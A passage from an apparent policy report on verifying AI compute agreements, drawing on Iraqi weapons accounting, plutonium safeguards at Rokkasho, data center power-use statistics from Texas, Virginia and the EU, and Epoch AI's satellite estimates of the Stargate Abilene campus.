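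By then the inspectors had left Iraq. A new inspection body, UNMOVIC, arrived in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA in 1991. It used the 1999 report as a starting point for its own list of unresolved issues. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) gave the example of some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that an Iraqi document suggested were unaccounted for. He warned the Council not to assume that the agent existed, but said he could not rule it out. A month later he repeated that inspectors had never claimed that Iraq still had such weapons, according to UN News' *Probe for Iraqi weapons should have continued*.

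US intelligence agencies had already gone further in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial stockpiles of chemical agents. The US WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) traces part of the error to Iraq's failure to account for stocks it had once declared. Analysts reasonably suspected that some remained, but they came to presume that Iraq had the weapons unless evidence showed otherwise. Some took contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. The discoveries of 1991 made this worse, because the agencies had underestimated Iraq once and did not want to do so again.

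The gaps were only one cause. The agencies also relied on a source who had invented his reports, and they misread an order for aluminum tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges because they could have been used there, although the tubes matched the rockets Iraq already made. Someone who finds spare transformers at a data center could make the same mistake by treating a possible use as the actual one.

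Iraq said that it had destroyed much of its stock in the summer of 1991. No inspectors were present, and Iraq could not produce adequate evidence afterwards. Blix reported that his experts had little hope of measuring what Iraq had poured into the ground years before. Destroying the chemicals this way would have left almost the same gap in the accounts as hiding them, so the gap was very weak evidence of either. Blix still had grounds to demand an explanation, because the Security Council had required Iraq to provide one, but a state can fail in that duty without hiding anything. Such a gap gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of concealment, even if it stays unexplained for years.

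Spare capacity at a data center should be easier to investigate than chemicals in the ground, since inspectors can follow the cables from a transformer to see what it powers. Equipment that has left the site poses a problem more like the one in Iraq, and the better model for handling it is the accounting for Iraq's Scud missiles. According to the United Nations note, UNSCOM had accounted for all 819 imported Scuds by April 1995, including those that Iraq had fired. It could do so because it had a firm figure for the imports and had supervised or verified the destruction of the missiles that Iraq had not fired. A state that scraps or resells surplus transformers under an AI agreement would have good reason to let inspectors watch and to keep the receipts.

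## Rokkasho, Japan: when measurement error exceeds the amount that matters

UNSCOM could account for Iraq's Scuds one by one because missiles can be counted. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, much of the plutonium will flow through tanks and pipes dissolved in acid, so inspectors have to measure it. Over a year, even good measurements can be off by enough plutonium for several bombs. The IAEA has known this since the planning stage and designed its inspections accordingly.

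### What the plant will handle

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Power companies can use the plutonium in new fuel, but a state could also use it in weapons. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. At that rate, it would probably produce less plutonium than the commonly cited figure of about 8 tonnes a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023) puts annual output at about 6.6 tonnes. The panel's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), expects 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel in fiscal 2030, which implies 6.4 tonnes at full capacity.

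Construction began in 1993, and JNFL has postponed completion 27 times, most recently to the end of March 2027. The provincial governor has said the plant will "definitely" miss that deadline, while the national government says the deadline is unchanged (Jiji Press, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026). In June 2026 JNFL finished explaining its design to the nuclear regulator, more than half a year late, and said it needed another three or four months to prepare an amended application (Saitama Shimbun, *再処理審査で原燃説明終了*, 2026). The plant was still incomplete in September (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

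### The balance

JNFL has already separated some plutonium at Rokkasho, so real accounts exist. Nuclear accountants draw up a balance for a set period:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The Japanese campaign group CNIC has published the 2007 figures for the section of the plant from separation onward. That section started the year with 737 kg of plutonium and gained 1,880 kg. About 4 kg went into waste or decayed, which should have left 2,613 kg. The closing inventory was 2,612 kg. Before rounding, the material unaccounted for was apparently 1.3 kg.

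The difference is so small partly because this balance starts with plutonium that JNFL had already separated. The earlier steps are harder to measure. Until the fuel dissolves, its plutonium content is calculated from the reactor's records, and some plutonium stays behind in the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% for a balance at a reprocessing plant. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is one of the main critics of safeguards (the IAEA's system of checks) at such plants.

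At Rokkasho, 1% of a year's plutonium would be 66 kg, or 80 kg if the plant produced 8 tonnes. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, is 8 kg. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

### Where to set the alarm

If the standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the yearly balance, is 80 kg, the balance will show a shortfall or surplus of more than 80 kg in about one year in three even when nobody takes anything. Inspectors therefore have to choose how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm.

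The IAEA used to calculate what accounting could achieve by allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring a 95% chance of detection. With normally distributed errors, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A real loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

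3.29 × relative error × throughput,

which comes to 263 kg here. Marvin Miller of MIT made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, evidently with a slightly lower throughput, and got 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Lyman describes Miller's figure as the amount a diversion must exceed before inspectors could call it one. But the alarm would go off at a measured shortfall of half that size, and 246 kg is the loss that would set it off 95% of the time.

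A lower threshold catches smaller losses but produces more false alarms:

| Alarm if the shortfall exceeds | False alarms in 100 honest years | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Chance of detecting an 80 kg loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 kg | 5 | 6% | 26% |
| 80 kg | 16 | 18% | 50% |
| 8 kg | 46 | 50% | 82% |

To detect an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, the alarm would have to go off even in years when the balance showed a surplus of up to 124 kg. It would then also go off in 94 of 100 years when nothing was missing, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from it. Lyman argues that the public would accept more false alarms than the IAEA does, as it has in airport security since 2001. That may be so, but a lower threshold hardly helps with losses near 8 kg. Detecting them reliably would require reducing the standard error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput.

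Inspectors can also draw up the balance more often. At 8 tonnes a year, about 154 kg would pass through the plant each week, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg. The same formula then gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg. Miller found that weekly balances could reveal the sudden removal of 8 kg. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs, which adds another error. A thief could also take 150 grams a week, too little for a single weekly balance to reveal. Adding up the balances would reveal the loss only if the errors were random and partly canceled out. If a tank gauge always reads 1% too high, the error grows with the total.

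### Shortfalls at other plants

Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium when the government announced in January 2003 that this was 206 kg less than expected. Three months later the government cut the gap to 59 kg, blamed a computational error and ruled out any removal, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Of the original gap, it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal tubes. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since waste is among the hardest things to measure.

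At a fuel factory on the same site, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, mostly as dust stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled it. Officials said they knew where it was, but their instrument for measuring the dust had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator spent $100 million to remove and clean the old boxes and install new ones, and by November 1996 the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

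Those gaps probably had innocent causes, but at Britain's Thorp plant the material had left the process. A pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed area, and nobody noticed for eight months. The first warning came from plutonium accounting in March 2005, before any safety alarm. So accounting can detect a large loss, but at Thorp it took much longer than the IAEA's goal of one month.

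### What the IAEA added

From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met in a forum called LASCAR to work out how to inspect plants of Rokkasho's size. They accepted that measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity. Process monitoring, which continuously tracks material as it moves through the plant, therefore became the "center piece" of inspection at Rokkasho, according to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010).

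This approach depends on inspectors knowing how the plant fits together, and the IAEA had learned from earlier plants that this is hard to establish after construction. The first reprocessing plant its inspectors visited, at West Valley, New York, in 1969, was already running, and they mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied down the readings. Operators later had to submit design information, but only six months before opening, when the building was already up. At Tokai, the IAEA had almost no say in the design, and the early inspection equipment added afterward was inadequate or unusable. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces design information verification at Rokkasho to these experiences.

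JNFL supplied preliminary designs very early. Inspectors could not check everything, so they checked the most important features completely and sampled the rest. They picked slightly fewer than 100 of the hundreds of tanks as mattering for safeguards. To calibrate a tank, workers add known amounts of liquid and record the gauge readings. Inspectors witnessed three such runs for the most important tanks and at least one for the next group, and relied on JNFL's data for the others. They also traced critical pipes, scanned rooms with a laser so they could later look for changes, and made random repeat checks just before workers closed the radioactive areas for good.

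These checks also found an honest mistake in the tank that measures the dissolved fuel. Its gauges blow air through tubes and measure the pressure. Metal sleeves around the tubes trapped the bubbles and distorted the readings, although Japanese engineers had built and tested an exact copy of the tank beforehand. JNFL had to cut the sleeves away because they could have caused an error in every balance the plant produced.

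The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Sensors record the volume and density of the liquid in the tanks, so inspectors can compare what leaves one tank with what arrives in the next. Cameras and radiation detectors follow the spent fuel from the storage pools to the shears. Seals and tamper-evident enclosures protect equipment and samples. About every ten days, inspectors are to use samples to verify the plutonium in the process. An on-site laboratory can analyze these samples, so they don't have to be shipped to Austria.

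Inspectors also visit at short notice. At Tokai, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three daily shifts while the plant ran. It relied more on unattended equipment at Rokkasho, which is remote, but Ehinger and Johnson still call trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

The IAEA shares much of the equipment with the Japanese authorities, and some of it with the operator, JNFL, to save money and space. Most of the shared systems originally had little protection against false data, and adding that protection later was expensive. JNFL must submit its declaration before it sees the inspectors' readings, since otherwise it could adjust its figures to match.

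### Critics and defenders

Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) predicted that safeguards at Rokkasho would be unable to detect the diversion of large quantities of plutonium each year. Lyman wrote in 2005 that he had seen no report claiming the Rokkasho system could meet the IAEA's detection goals. He also argued that the system depended on full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and JNFL, and would probably fail in a hostile state. He appears to have been mistaken in his complaint that the IAEA shared its laboratory with the operator. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority describes it as a joint laboratory of the IAEA and Japan, and Ehinger and Johnson also say it serves the two inspectorates.

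The defenders largely concede the statistics. Johnson, who had helped to develop the IAEA's approach to the plant, and Ehinger argue that monitoring the process from end to end gives the assurance that measurements cannot. *Collaboration between IAEA Japan State Authorities and JNFL* likewise calls the work at Rokkasho a success. The argument for monitoring is reasonable, because someone diverting plutonium would have to deceive the tank sensors, cameras and samples at the same time. But Johnson and Ehinger give no estimate, in this argument or in their 2009 report, of the chance that the whole system would detect an 8 kg loss, so Lyman's question about the goals remains open. His point about cooperation also seems right, since Ehinger and Johnson themselves stress how much depends on the state's participation.

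### The same problem at a large data center

A diversion at a data center could also be small compared with the error in the site's total but large compared with the limit in an agreement. Suppose a campus draws 1,000 MW and inspectors can predict how much power its declared work uses to within 1%. That 10 MW error could hide about 3,400 of the chips in the earlier example, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than four days and 10^25 in about five weeks. A 1% error is optimistic because, although the meter may be that accurate, the prediction also depends on how heavily the declared chips are used.

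Smaller balances should help here too, but inspectors would get them by metering each hall separately instead of reading the campus meters more often. In a hall that draws 5 MW, a 1% error is 50 kW, less than half the load of one rack of GB200 chips. The operator could still spread undeclared chips thinly over many halls, but would then have to connect them across the campus. Inspectors who had checked the cabling during construction could look for the new fiber.

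Plutonium is easier for an inspector to account for because it doesn't disappear, apart from slow and predictable decay. The operator at Tokai could open the boxes years later and recover the dust. Computing leaves no material to measure, so if no one recorded how many operations a chip performed at the time, a later inspection can't recover the figure. A training run does leave a model behind, but its owner can copy it to another site and delete the original.

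The chips remain, and inspectors can count them as they did the Scuds. Krawec proposes a hardware inventory modeled on the IAEA's itemized lists of nuclear material, which feed into balances like the one above. A balance of chips would have no 1% measurement error, but it could not show what the chips had computed.

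## Texas, Virginia and the European Union: how much capacity ordinary data centers leave unused

An inspector who finds more transformers and chillers than the declared chips need must still judge whether an honest operator would have bought as many. Texas and Virginia offer good evidence, because grid companies there record both how much power data centers arrange to draw and how much they actually draw. In both states, data centers' peak load is usually a little under half of what they arranged.

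### Texas: requests cut in half

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that covers most of the state and forecasts its power demand. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), presented by three ERCOT executives in April 2025, explains how ERCOT would discount requests for power that come through local utilities. Data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 had drawn 49.8% of the power they requested, so ERCOT would count new ones at 49.8% of their requests. It would also assume that every new large load starts 180 days late, since recent ones had been about 220 days late on average.

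ERCOT made a third cut for projects that had no signed agreement, only a letter from an officer of the local utility vouching for them. Of the load that utilities had promised in such letters for 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. A 100 MW data center with only a letter therefore counted as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498, or about 28 MW, and one with a contract counted as about 50 MW. However, the state regulator approved a version for planning power lines that counted contracted loads in full, according to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025). The regulator would presumably rather risk having too many lines than too few.

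The 49.8% is more useful to an inspector than the 55.4%, which mostly reflects projects that were late or never built. But the 49.8% compares the power used with the power requested, and a developer can request 100 MW and then install equipment for only 60 MW. An inspector who adds up the ratings of the installed equipment may therefore find a smaller surplus than the grid records suggest, or a larger one if the operator has installed many spare units.

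Meter readings over several years give a similar figure. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, used readings from 54 Texas sites: 28 cloud data centers, 13 cryptocurrency mines, 7 colocation sites (which rent space and power to other companies) and 6 large AI sites. They divided each site's daily peak by the grid connection that the authorities had approved for it. After two years of operation, sites' highest ratio to date averaged 40 to 50%. The typical daily peak stayed at about 20% of the connection for nearly three years, then rose slowly to 30% by the end of the data. These averages come from sites with at least four and a half years of history, so few of those sites can have been designed for today's AI chips.

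The result also depends on which peak one uses. By June 2026, ERCOT had approved 8,926 MW of large loads to connect, including mines and other industry (ERCOT, 2026). Their individual peaks that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44%. The share had been 53% in November 2025 (ERCOT, 2025), and it fell because ERCOT approved another 1,400 MW while use hardly changed. Adding up each load's all-time peak instead of its monthly peak gives 5.9 GW in the April figures (ERCOT, 2026), or about 65% of the approved load. An inspector who compares a site with "normal" use should make sure that both figures refer to the same kind of peak.

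ERCOT's forecasting changed again in 2026. The utilities' figures produced a preliminary forecast of 368 GW by 2032, more than four times that June's peak demand of 83 GW. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the regulator two ways to lower the forecast: an updated ratio of how many promised loads had started on time, or Batch Zero, a one-time study of projects of 75 MW or more that are waiting to connect. On 18 June the regulator chose Batch Zero, replacing the observed ratio with a check on how far each project has come. ERCOT (2026) expected roughly 100 GW of the 450 GW requested to qualify.

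The check soon became stricter. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped giving large data centers and mines approval to switch on. This held up 17 sites that had finished every other step. Many developers must attest that they have ordered the equipment that takes 18 months or longer to arrive, and ERCOT (2026) lists purchase orders and delivery schedules as further evidence that might be used. ERCOT may also inspect some sites that want to start before April 2027. Its report is due on 10 December 2026.

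An inspector under an AI agreement would want much the same records, although ERCOT is looking for projects with too little equipment rather than too much. A developer that doesn't answer ERCOT also loses its place in the study, a sanction that international inspectors would probably lack.

### Virginia: contracts and meters

Dominion Energy supplies the world's largest data center market, in Virginia, and has metered its data center customers separately since 2013. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), by the director of Dominion's data center practice, reports that these customers' billed demand grew from 462 MW in 2013 to 3,584 MW in 2024. Their service agreements for 2024 totaled 8,115 MW, so they used 44% of what they had contracted. For 2025, Dominion expected 4,149 MW of demand against 8,885 MW of agreements, or 47%.

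Lower demand at night and on weekends explains little of this gap, because Blackwell puts the industry's load factor (average load divided by peak load) at about 90%. Virginia's data centers draw power steadily, but far less than they contracted for.

Headline figures make the gap look much larger. In a letter to PJM, the regional grid operator, Blackwell (2026) reported 47 GW under contract in July 2025, compared with a 2025 peak of 4 GW. Dividing one by the other gives 9%, but most of the 47 GW belonged to projects without a meter:

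| Contract | Capacity | What the customer has committed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering letter | 30.1 GW | A $250,000 deposit for a study, with no duty to build |
| Construction letter | 7.1 GW | Repaying Dominion's costs if the project is canceled |
| Electric service agreement | 9.8 GW | A contracted capacity, with collateral; required before Dominion sets a meter |

Dominion forecasts only 16.6 GW of demand by 2046, but the contracted total has kept growing. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* that it rose by more than 5 GW in the first part of 2026. An inspector comparing a site with its contract would have to use the service agreement, because the other two types of contract describe buildings that may never exist.

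### Why honest operators have capacity to spare

Many sites are not full yet. Operators prefer to install power infrastructure before they need it, and Blackwell estimates that cloud companies take three to five years to reach full load. Colocation companies take five to seven years because they must first find tenants, while cryptocurrency miners need about a year. At least half of the six AI sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied began computing as soon as they had power, but the slowest took around two years. Inspectors can check this explanation fairly easily by looking for empty rows.

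Colocation also creates a surplus that lasts after the building fills up. A tenant may pay for 10 MW to be sure of having it and then use only 5 MW. The building's owner may not know what the tenant plans to do with the rest, so an inspector would have to ask the tenant too.

Speculative requests inflate the grid records further. Several colocation companies may each request power to serve the same customer, though only one will win the business. Developers may also apply for similar projects in several places, and ERCOT now requires many of them to disclose this. But few companies would buy chillers for a customer they might not get, so an inspector who starts from delivered equipment can largely ignore speculative requests.

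Redundancy probably explains little of the gap in Texas or Virginia, because a grid contract normally covers the load a site expects to draw and leaves out its spare units. It matters a great deal, however, to anyone adding up nameplate capacity. If a site has a full duplicate of its power equipment and its load is half its firm capacity, it uses only a quarter of the total nameplate capacity.

Operators also need enough power for the hottest day of the year. Suppose a site with 100 MW of IT equipment needs 140 MW in a heat wave but only 120 MW in mild weather, when the chillers work less. One-seventh of its supply then sits idle for most of the year. An inspector can remove most of this effect by using the load on a hot day instead of the yearly average.

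Future hardware gives operators another reason to buy electrical equipment early. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and a GB200 up to about 1,200, so replacing one with the other raises the chips' maximum power draw by about 70%. Heavy electrical equipment is slow to arrive. Dominion refunds customers' deposits for it when the site receives power, and Blackwell notes that this typically happens about three years after the order. An operator who expects to upgrade in three years may therefore have to order transformers now. Inspectors cannot verify an intention to upgrade, but a budget or chip order that predates the inspection would be evidence of it.

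Finally, computers seldom draw as much power as their nameplates allow. *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-Sized Computer* (Fan, Weber and Barroso, 2007) reported one of the first large measurements of this gap, taken on groups of up to 15,000 Google servers over about six months. A typical server had a nameplate rating of 251 watts but never drew more than 145 watts in the tests. Servers also rarely peaked together, so the load of a whole data center stayed below 72% of the sum of its servers' measured peaks. Google could therefore have run 39% more machines on the same supply. If all the servers had resembled the typical one, the data center would have peaked at about 42% of their combined nameplate ratings.

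Because these causes multiply, they can leave much of a site's capacity unused even if none of them is large. For example, a data center with a 100 MW connection might keep 10% in reserve for hot weather, fill 65% of the remaining capacity and run servers that peak at 80% of their rating. Its peak load would be 100 × 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 47 MW, close to what Texas and Virginia report.

### AI halls run closer to their ratings

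A recent counterpart to Google's measurement is *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), by Vercellino, Willard and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They recorded the power that H100 servers drew while training models, fine-tuning them (training a finished model further) and answering users' requests, then used the readings to simulate a year of operation at two sites. The simulated 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning peaked at about 7.3 MW, or 73% of its rated IT power, even with every server busy. The simulated 1 MW site for answering requests peaked at 80%.

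The 73% is close to Google's 72%, but the causes differ. Google's servers fell short mainly because they did not all peak at once. In the simulation, every server was busy, but the jobs did not use the chips to their full capacity.

Large training runs probably come much closer to those limits. The jobs in this experiment used at most 64 chips. One adapted an existing language model with a method that spends time moving data between the chips and ordinary memory, and another trained a fairly small image generator. In a stress test, the same chips drew 696 of their rated 700 watts. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 3% headroom in training and 21% in inference at cloud data centers. Training leaves so little because its chips work in step, so their power use peaks together.

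The main switchboards at Meta's AI site also had only about 5% of their capacity to spare on average. An AI hall full of working chips might therefore peak at between 73% and 97% of its rated IT power, with serious training runs near the top of that range.

Average use is lower because servers wait between jobs. With 80% of its servers busy on average, the simulated training site drew 59% of its rating over the year, just under the 60 to 80% that Epoch AI gives for large AI sites. An idle server drew about 12% of its rating, so if a row of supposedly idle servers draws half its rating, inspectors can tell that it is doing some kind of work.

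Even so, an AI campus as a whole may be far from full. Its owner may, for example, have finished only two of eight halls, with power equipment for all eight already on site. Inspectors would do better to judge each hall by its contents than to apply a single ratio to the whole campus.

### The European Union's yearly declarations

The European Union already requires operators to declare their data centers, although the purpose is to save energy. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators must report every data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

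That threshold would be low enough for most AI agreements. After allowing for the power used by servers and networking, as Epoch AI does, 500 kW can run about 240 GB200 chips. Those chips would need roughly seven weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP, the lowest training limit researchers have proposed, and more than a year to perform 10^25.

The exemption for data centers that exclusively serve defense and civil protection is a more serious gap. It makes sense in an energy law, since armed forces don't want to publish their electricity use, but in an AI agreement it would leave out some of the sites that other governments would most want to know about. Negotiators would probably have to replace it with confidential declarations or limited inspections.

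For each site, the operator reports its location, floor area, installed IT power, total energy use, IT energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy. An inspector could check some of these figures against each other. If a site declares 20 MW of installed IT equipment, that equipment can use at most 175 GWh in a year of 8,760 hours, so a reported IT energy use of 200 GWh would point to undeclared equipment or a mistake.

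This ceiling would catch only a large or careless diversion. If the declared equipment ran at half its rating, it would use about 88 GWh, and hidden servers could use nearly as much again before the total passed 175 GWh. Inspectors could also check the ratio of total energy to IT energy. An unusually high ratio at a modern site could mean the cooling is poor or the operator has left some computers out of the IT figure.

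The form lacks most of what an inspector would need for a closer comparison. It has no field for the number and type of AI chips, so nobody can calculate how much power the chips should draw. It also has no inventory of transformers, switchgear and chillers. Its energy figures are yearly totals, which could hide a two-week training run. A cluster that draws 10 MW for two weeks uses 3.4 GWh, less than 4% of the 88 GWh in the example.

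Those fields would be easy to add, but an operator could leave an undeclared cluster out of all of them. Inspectors would therefore still have to compare the reported energy with the utility's meter readings.

Researchers outside government can't make that comparison, because the public sees only national and EU-wide totals. The European Commission's first technical report on the scheme, in 2025, also found that many data centers covered by the rules had not reported. Presumably few of their operators were hiding a cluster, so a missing declaration would be weak evidence of diversion too, at least in the first years of an agreement.

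### A range for the normal surplus

The measurements fall into two groups, depending on what one compares the load with.

| Sites | Load compared with | Share used at peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas data centers due in 2022–2024 | Power requested | 50% |
| Texas sites after two years | Approved connection | 40–50% |
| Texas large loads, June 2026 | Approved connection | 44% |
| Virginia data centers, 2024 | Contracted capacity | 44% |
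| Google data center, 2007 | Servers' measured peaks | 72% |
| Simulated AI sites, 2026 | Rated IT power | 73–80% |
| AI training in cloud data centers | Rated power | about 97% |

A whole site normally peaks at 40 to 50% of its contracted connection. That range is an average, and many honest sites will fall outside it. A data center in its first year, for example, might use 10% of its connection. A hall full of working AI chips normally leaves much less unused, between 3% and 27% of its rated IT power.

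The earlier example of 10,000 declared chips, with equipment for 1.9 times their load, therefore looks quite ordinary. Honest sites have such a surplus so often that finding one raises the odds of diversion only slightly. An inspector would learn more if an operator declared a hall full of chips on a training run but the meter showed half the expected load, because some of the declared chips might be somewhere else.

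Low use at the meter also doesn't indicate a hidden cluster, because unused power can't run chips. Once a hidden cluster is switched on, the site will use a larger share of its connection than comparable honest sites. Suppose the declared chips at a site with a 100 MW connection should draw 45 MW. If a meter that covers all the site's power sources shows 45 MW, the spare capacity is idle for now. If it shows 85 MW, a grid company would see a customer using an unusually large share of its connection, and only someone who knew how many chips the operator had declared would ask about the other 40 MW.

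## Stargate in Abilene, Texas: estimating capacity from equipment

Grid companies record how much power a data center draws, but not how much computing its equipment could support. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for 99 AI sites, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. One of them is the Stargate campus in Abilene, where the developer Crusoe has built eight buildings for chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Oracle said in September 2026 that six of the buildings were ready, totaling 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, which would bring the campus to 824 MW of IT power.

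### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the cooling equipment because AI buildings produce so much heat that this equipment usually has to stand outdoors. Analysts first identify the type of cooling from high-resolution images. At Abilene, they saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognized them as air-cooled chillers. Analysts then count the units and use a statistical model to estimate how much heat each one can remove. The model is based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and relates a unit's capacity to features such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models.

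Two formulas turn cooling capacity into electrical capacity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the chillers also remove. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment, and electrical losses, lighting and small uses take the rest. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4, that would make the cooling overhead roughly 1.1 to 1.2. Epoch AI lowers the peak PUE to 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, which run unusually efficient sites.

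A third formula gives the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For GB200 chips the two overheads are 1.53 and 1.14, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. If the number of chips is known, analysts can reverse this formula to calculate IT power. Epoch AI trusts that result more than one based on cooling, but the chip count is harder to obtain.

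Suppose inspectors find 60 chillers beside a building, each able to remove 2 MW of heat, for a total of 120 MW. With a cooling overhead of 1.15, the chillers can support 120 ÷ 1.15, or about 104 MW of IT power, and the facility power is about 146 MW. Dividing 104 MW by 1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 gives about 50,000 GB200 chips. The chiller figures are invented, but the results are close to those for one Abilene building.

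The amount of computing a megawatt can power depends heavily on the age of the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building of a Google campus in Nebraska at 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, has about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which opened in mid-2026, has about 111,000, and a fifth planned for 2028 would have 401,000. If nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. That is reasonable for a company that follows its usual buying pattern, but an inspector looking for diversion can't assume the owner did so. An owner could also replace the chips in an old building and multiply its computing without adding a chiller.

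### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI had six estimates of an Abilene building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity, and others from its cooling and chip models. Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

Published figures allow several similar calculations. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives a campus total of 1.2 GW, a first phase of 206 MW in two buildings, and room for up to 50,000 GB200s in each building. Mortenson built the substations, and its *Abilene Data Center Development* describes one of 200 MW and another of 1 GW.

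| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campus total | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| First phase, read as IT power | 206 MW ÷ 2 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Chip count | 50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 | 147 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |

The chip count gives exactly the figure that Epoch AI chose, so it is probably where the 147 MW came from.

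These four results agree closely, but they are not independent. Three of them use Crusoe's own numbers, and the substations serve the same building plan. Oracle's 618 MW for six buildings also works out to 103 MW each, the same as Crusoe's first phase. If a developer had published a false but consistent plan, these figures would agree just as well. The chillers are better evidence because anyone with a satellite image can count them.

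Even honest figures can be ambiguous. Crusoe calls the 206 MW "data center capacity" but does not say whether it includes cooling. If the figure includes cooling, each building would have only about 74 MW for computing, too little to run 50,000 chips at full power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that reports on the Stargate sites sometimes give IT power and sometimes facility power.

The chip count has a similar problem. Crusoe's report refers to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, and that many racks would need more than 7 GW. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two AI chips, and 50,000 modules would need about 209 MW of IT power. Epoch AI takes phrases like this to mean individual chips, which fits the other evidence from Abilene. An agreement would have to define what counts as a chip, because otherwise a state could halve its declared total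 by counting modules.

The range from 139 to 190 MW spans 51 MW of facility power, which corresponds to about 36 MW of IT power, or some 17,000 chips in a single building. Part of the uncertainty comes from the PUE. According to *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026), Crusoe designed the first phase for a yearly PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. With 103 MW of IT equipment, that gives 124 to 144 MW. The peak value would probably be somewhat higher.

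### How accurate the cooling model is

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it compared the model's results with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger than this range suggests. A further analysis found that about 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

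If satellite images suggested that a building like those at Abilene held 50,000 chips, there would be an 80% chance that the true number was between about 36,000 and 70,000. The images could therefore cast doubt on a declaration of 30,000 chips but not on one of 40,000. Counting the chillers at all eight buildings wouldn't help much, because any mistake about one chiller's capacity would apply to every identical unit.

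Product specifications suggest that the error could be even larger, with a unit's real capacity being twice or half what the model predicts, depending mainly on the temperatures of the water and the outside air. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

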